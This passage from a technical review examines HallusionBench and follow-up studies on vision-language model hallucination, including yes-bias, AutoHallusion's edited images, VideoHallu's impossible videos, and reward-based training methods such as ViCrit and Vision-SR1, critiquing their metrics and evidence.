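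Sun and colleagues also criticise earlier tests for averaging results over original and edited pictures, which can hide large differences between models. In their own data, GPT-5 averaged 48% on the illusions and GPT-5 Nano 47%, but GPT-5 got nearly all the originals right and nearly all the edited ones wrong, while GPT-5 Nano did about equally well on both. HallusionBench's question-pair accuracy already avoids this problem, since GPT-5 could not have scored above 4.45% under its rule. If the leaderboard's single score is an average that includes the accuracy on all answers, it still has some of the problem.

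### Do the two question types behave differently?

If the two question types work as intended, a picture should help more with visual-dependent questions than with visual-supplement ones, which a model might answer from memory. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 951 questions with pictures. They ran three fairly small models (InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 Nano) with and without the pictures, and calculated how much the picture raised average accuracy on each question.

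The gain did not separate the two types of question. When one question of each type is picked at random, the visual-dependent one has the larger gain 49% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUC of 0.49), which is no better than chance. Degtiarev and colleagues see this as a limit of their method, not a fault in HallusionBench. They designed the method for questions with four options and conclude that it isn't reliable for yes/no questions, where a model that guesses without the picture is right half the time. Their check for wrong labels doesn't work on yes/no questions either.

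Another reason to give the 0.49 little weight is that pictures should help much more on some visual-supplement questions than on others. Of the 360 with pictures, 190 have an edited picture. On a map that swaps New Mexico and Texas, memory gives the wrong answer, so looking at the map should help more than it does on a question where the model could only guess. On the 170 with original pictures, memory may already be enough, so the picture may add little. Even perfect labels might therefore not have produced a score far from 0.5.

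One result does offer modest evidence that visual-supplement and visual-dependent questions differ as intended, though it comes from only three models. Degtiarev and colleagues counted the questions on which the models did exactly as well without the picture as with it. They then shuffled the no-picture results among the questions 999 times to estimate how many such ties chance would produce. The excess over chance was 7.6 percentage points for visual-supplement questions and 3.4 for visual-dependent ones.

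### How reliable are yes/no questions?

A more general doubt concerns the yes-or-no format. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, negated the questions in POPE and a similar benchmark, AMBER, so that every right answer flipped. If the tests measured only what models see, a model that did well on one form should do well on the other. Across 20 versions of nine open models, scores on the two forms correlated at only about 0.36. Running the same questions twice gave correlations above 0.99, so random variation wasn't the cause. Qwen-VL-7B, for example, got 79% of the original POPE questions right but only 50% of the negated ones, because it answered no to almost all the negated questions.

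Yan and colleagues did not include HallusionBench, which has some protection against this problem. It asks in separate questions whether one circle is larger than, smaller than or the same size as another, and it comes with two measures of yes bias. But the toolkits' standard results include only the three accuracies, so a leaderboard reader can't tell whether a low-scoring model failed to see something or just tended to give the same answer.

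The problem is also smaller in newer models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 gave opposite answers to opposite questions 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But in 31% of all pairs, GPT-5's two answers were consistent with each other and both wrong.

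## What else have the Maryland groups done on the reliability of these models?

The HallusionBench team has worked on the same failures in at least five other papers, one before the benchmark and four after it. In some, the team looks for more pictures that models get wrong, and in others it trains models to make fewer errors. Microsoft researchers co-wrote two of the papers and Tencent researchers a third. TRAILS supported contributors to two of the papers, but it isn't known to have funded HallusionBench.

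The benchmark's senior authors no longer all work at Maryland. The university's *Furong Huang* page lists Huang as an associate professor with a strong emphasis on models for robotics. Zhou, formerly an assistant professor at Maryland, is now a visiting assistant professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, according to its *Tianyi Zhou* page.

### Teaching models to say no

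The earliest of the five papers, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), dealt with yes bias. Liu, Lin and colleagues attributed the bias to training data made up almost entirely of positive instructions, which concern things that are in the picture. Their remedy was LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions with answers that also includes negative instructions, which contain something false.

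GPT-4 wrote the instructions without seeing any pictures. For most of them, the researchers gave it captions and object positions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with about 21 labelled regions each. For the negative instructions, they had GPT-4 mention objects that weren't there, give real objects the wrong attributes, or change facts such as names and events. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

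Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models, MiniGPT4 and mPLUG-Owl, on this data. On POPE, a test of yes/no questions about objects in photographs, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects it was asked about were chosen at random. It rose only from 60% to 65% when they were objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture, where learned associations should cause the most errors. The mix of training instructions also affected accuracy. A model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative instructions got 92% of the positive test questions right, but one trained only on negative instructions got 10%, presumably because it had learned to say no to nearly everything.

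LRV-Instruction scored 8.79% on HallusionBench's question pairs, no better than MiniGPT4 or the original mPLUG-Owl. Across all answers, it beat MiniGPT4 but not mPLUG-Owl.

This suggests that learning to reject false statements about photographs doesn't carry over to doctored maps, charts and optical illusions. It is weaker evidence against balanced training in general, because the HallusionBench table isn't a controlled comparison of one model before and after the training, and question-pair accuracy is so strict that a modest gain might not show. Liu and colleagues also left the vision encoders unchanged, so their training could change how a model responds to a question but could do little about detail the encoder had already lost. Even their own model did worse on real objects with wrong attributes than on nonexistent objects, and they called for stronger encoders.

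### Building pictures that contradict expectations

HallusionBench took a lot of manual work, and several of its authors soon set out to automate the job. *AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) raises two other concerns about hand-made tests. Hand-picked examples may be rare corner cases, and failures on them would then be weak evidence of how a model usually goes wrong. A small, fixed test also stops being valid once developers tune models on it, because a model can overfit to the examples without getting better at using pictures in general. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that can keep producing new examples.

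The program targets one model at a time and starts with a scene full of familiar associations. The target model fills in the details of a setting such as an office, and the image generator DALL-E 3 draws it. For real-world images, the researchers used 126 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. An object detector checks what each picture contains.

The program then asks the model, in text alone, what it would expect in such a scene, and edits the picture to contradict the answer. There are three kinds of edit:

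- Abnormal object insertion pastes in something out of place, such as a cooking pot in an office.
- Paired object insertion adds one of two things that usually go together, such as a coffee maker, and the program later asks about the other, such as coffee beans.
- Correlated object removal erases something that the rest of the scene strongly suggests.

Wu and colleagues express the choice of an abnormal object q* as

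q* = argmax over q of Σ d(f(c, q), y), summed over every c in the scene.

Here f(c, q) is what the language model, without the picture, predicts about object q given that c is present. y is the truth about q, and d is large when the two disagree. The formula picks the object that the scene as a whole makes least likely. To remove an object, the program minimises the same sum, which picks the object the scene makes most likely. To choose a pair of objects, it looks for the smallest single value of d, which indicates the strongest link.

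After the edit, the program asks the model whether the object is in the picture and where it is in relation to other things. It asks each question several times with different amounts of context. Sometimes it puts the model's own caption before the question, since a caption that leaves the object out may mislead the model further.

No one has to label the answers by hand, because the program made the edit and can check replies against it. Edits sometimes fail, so the program also checks whether a model's answers are consistent, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In one example, GPT-4V answered that no smartphone was visible, but when the question first mentioned a person in the image, it answered that the person seemed to be holding one, so at least one answer was wrong. The program also looks for conflicts between a model's answers and its caption of the whole picture. GPT-4V-Turbo,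 a version of GPT-4V, does the marking. When the researchers inspected the successful cases, they found that it had marked 92.6% of the questions and answers correctly.

### Why 97.7% is not an error rate

Wu and colleagues report that AutoHallusion induced hallucinations in 97.7% of cases with synthetic pictures and 98.7% with real-world ones. These are averages over three kinds of edit and five models: GPT-4V-Turbo, Gemini Pro Vision, Claude 3, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT4. The lowest individual result was 93.0%.

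A case counts as a success if the model answers any question about a picture incorrectly or contradicts itself once. A model that got 40% of questions wrong, with each error independent, would make at least one error in eight questions 98% of the time. The program also designs the pictures around the target model's own learned associations, so they are far from a random sample. When the researchers tested MiniGPT4 on pictures with abnormal objects chosen for GPT-4V-Turbo, the share of cases with a wrong answer fell from 95% to 72%.

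The researchers also selected some of their examples by hand to make a fixed benchmark. GPT-4V-Turbo answered 66% of its questions correctly, although the search had found a failure in at least 93% of its cases for every kind of edit. Neither number is the error rate a user would see with ordinary photographs and ordinary questions, but the 66% is at least a share of individual answers. (Claude 3, which came second on HallusionBench, was last here, with 37%.)

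A high success rate also doesn't show that memory caused the failures. The researchers compared GPT-4V-Turbo's results for inserted objects that clashed with the scene, objects picked at random and objects that belonged there. The figures are percentages of cases.

| Inserted object | Any failure | Any wrong answer | Wrong about whether the object was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of place | 96.0 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
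| Random | 98.5 | 82.0 | 50.5 |
| Fits the scene | 93.0 | 65.5 | 27.5 |

The overall success rate hardly changed when the object fitted the scene, so the clash between object and scene can't explain most of it. The last column is better evidence for the role of memory, because GPT-4V-Turbo was more than twice as likely to be wrong about an object's presence when the object was out of place. Enlarging the pasted object from 100 to 400 pixels a side cut the success rate from 98.0% to 89.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra failures on small objects to the vision encoder, which makes them visual illusions rather than language hallucinations in HallusionBench's terms.

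AutoHallusion is better at supplying new test examples than at diagnosing models' failures. It can replace examples that developers have trained on, but a model could still learn to expect pasted objects, especially since the researchers admit that the pasting is often easy to see. Its questions cover only whether objects are present and where they are, so it can't replace HallusionBench's tests with charts, maps and reversed sequences.

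### Videos that break the laws of physics

*VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou co-authored, extended the idea to video. Five experts wrote 141 prompts meant to make video generators produce something impossible. The researchers ran each prompt through seven generators, including Sora and Veo 2, to produce 987 videos, and experts wrote 3,233 questions about them. In one video, a watermelon explodes when shot and then returns to one piece. Vision-language models tended to answer that it broke, as a real watermelon would.

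None of the 20 models tested got more than 51.4% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.8% and GPT-4o 45.5%. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to models relying on common sense instead of the video. The watermelon example supports that, but the test doesn't pair each impossible video with a normal one, so its overall score can't distinguish errors caused by assumptions from errors caused by failing to notice what happened.

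Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help. Video-R1, a model trained to reason about real videos, dropped from 50.8% to 48.3% when it reasoned before answering. A similar model, VideoChat-R1, rose from 44.2% to 45.3%, although the paper describes short answers as generally better. With or without reasoning, both scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were built from, which scored 51.0%. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that step-by-step reasoning increased hallucination on still pictures.

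Training on relevant examples helped a little. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 questions about physics in real videos and then on 800 of their own questions about synthetic videos, keeping the test videos separate. Its score rose from 51.0% to 54.2%. Training on the 800 synthetic-video questions alone raised it to 53.4%, while training on 3,000 general questions about real videos raised it to 51.5%.

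### Finding a planted error

In *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Huang's group returned to training on false statements, but with a task that a model can't solve by habitually answering yes or no. They started with detailed captions by human annotators, about 196 words long on average. GPT-4 changed one phrase in each to something plausible but wrong. The model being trained sees the picture and the altered caption and has to find the wrong words.

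The answer is a few words long, so a program can check it by matching text. During training, the model makes several attempts at each example and becomes more likely to produce answers like the better-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues made 875,000 altered captions and trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The share of the larger model's own captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 26.4% to 21.0%, and the smaller model's fell from 28.0% to 25.2%. Scores also rose on tests of charts and visual mathematics, although most of the training pictures were everyday photographs.

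On a separate set of 607 planted errors, which people checked, the smaller model improved from 21.9% to 35.6%. The larger one rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%, because losses on some kinds of error nearly cancelled out gains on others. Its accuracy fell from 54% to 25% on errors about text in the picture, and from 28% to 17% on spatial errors. Wang and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training data. Many HallusionBench questions depend on reading labels and comparing positions, so better captions wouldn't necessarily bring a better score there.

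### Is the stated reasoning faithful to the picture?

A model may describe a picture wrongly and still give the right answer, and training that rewards only right answers does nothing to discourage this. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to reward the description too. Fuxiao Liu, joint first author of HallusionBench, is a co-author.

The method runs the same model twice. On the first pass, the model sees the picture and the question, writes a description of everything relevant, reasons from it and answers. It earns a reward if the answer is right. On the second pass, it gets only the question and its own description, and the description earns a separate reward if the model can still reach the right answer. For each pass, the researchers subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the training signal for a good description separate from the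 signal for a good answer. The two passes then count equally.

They trained three open models on about 47,000 examples, and ran a control in which only the final answer earned a reward. These are the HallusionBench scores:

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.1 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

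Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on right answers, and rewarding the description added 0.9 to 2.3 points. The results are reported without saying which of HallusionBench's accuracy measures was used. If the scores are the percentage of all answers that were correct, the trained 7B model's 68.9 is no better than the 69.5 that Wizwand lists for the untrained model, apparently on that measure. The 3B model's initial 27.1 would then also be far below guessing, which would suggest replies in the wrong format more than misread pictures.

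HallusionBench's yes/no format isn't enough to attribute each error cleanly to language hallucination or visual illusion, though Li, Yu and colleagues write that it is. The diagnosis needs both halves of a control pair, and even then some errors are classed as mixed.

Their own measure of faithfulness, the language shortcut rate, is more informative. It is the share of questions that a model answers correctly although its description doesn't contain enough information. Gemini 2.5 Flash checks each description by trying to answer the question from it without the picture. On HallusionBench, the description reward lowered the 7B model's rate from 9.1% to 6.8% but raised the 3B model's from 8.5% to 10.1%. Across all seven tests, the simple average of the 7B model's rates is 8.7% with or without the reward, although the paper prints 9.8% and 10.1%. The 3B model's average fell from 9.1% to 8.4%.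 The evidence that the method makes descriptions more faithful is therefore weak.

A description can also pass the check without being faithful. If a model has already learned that Texas is larger than New Mexico, it can include that in its description of an ordinary map without using the image, and still earn both rewards. Gemini will also get some yes/no questions right by luck, which makes the shortcut rate look lower than it is.

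*Journey Before Destination* (2025) checks more directly whether each step in a model's reasoning that describes the picture does so accurately. It finds that faithful reasoning and correct final answers are only weakly related, so a higher HallusionBench score alone is poor evidence that a model's explanation matches the picture.
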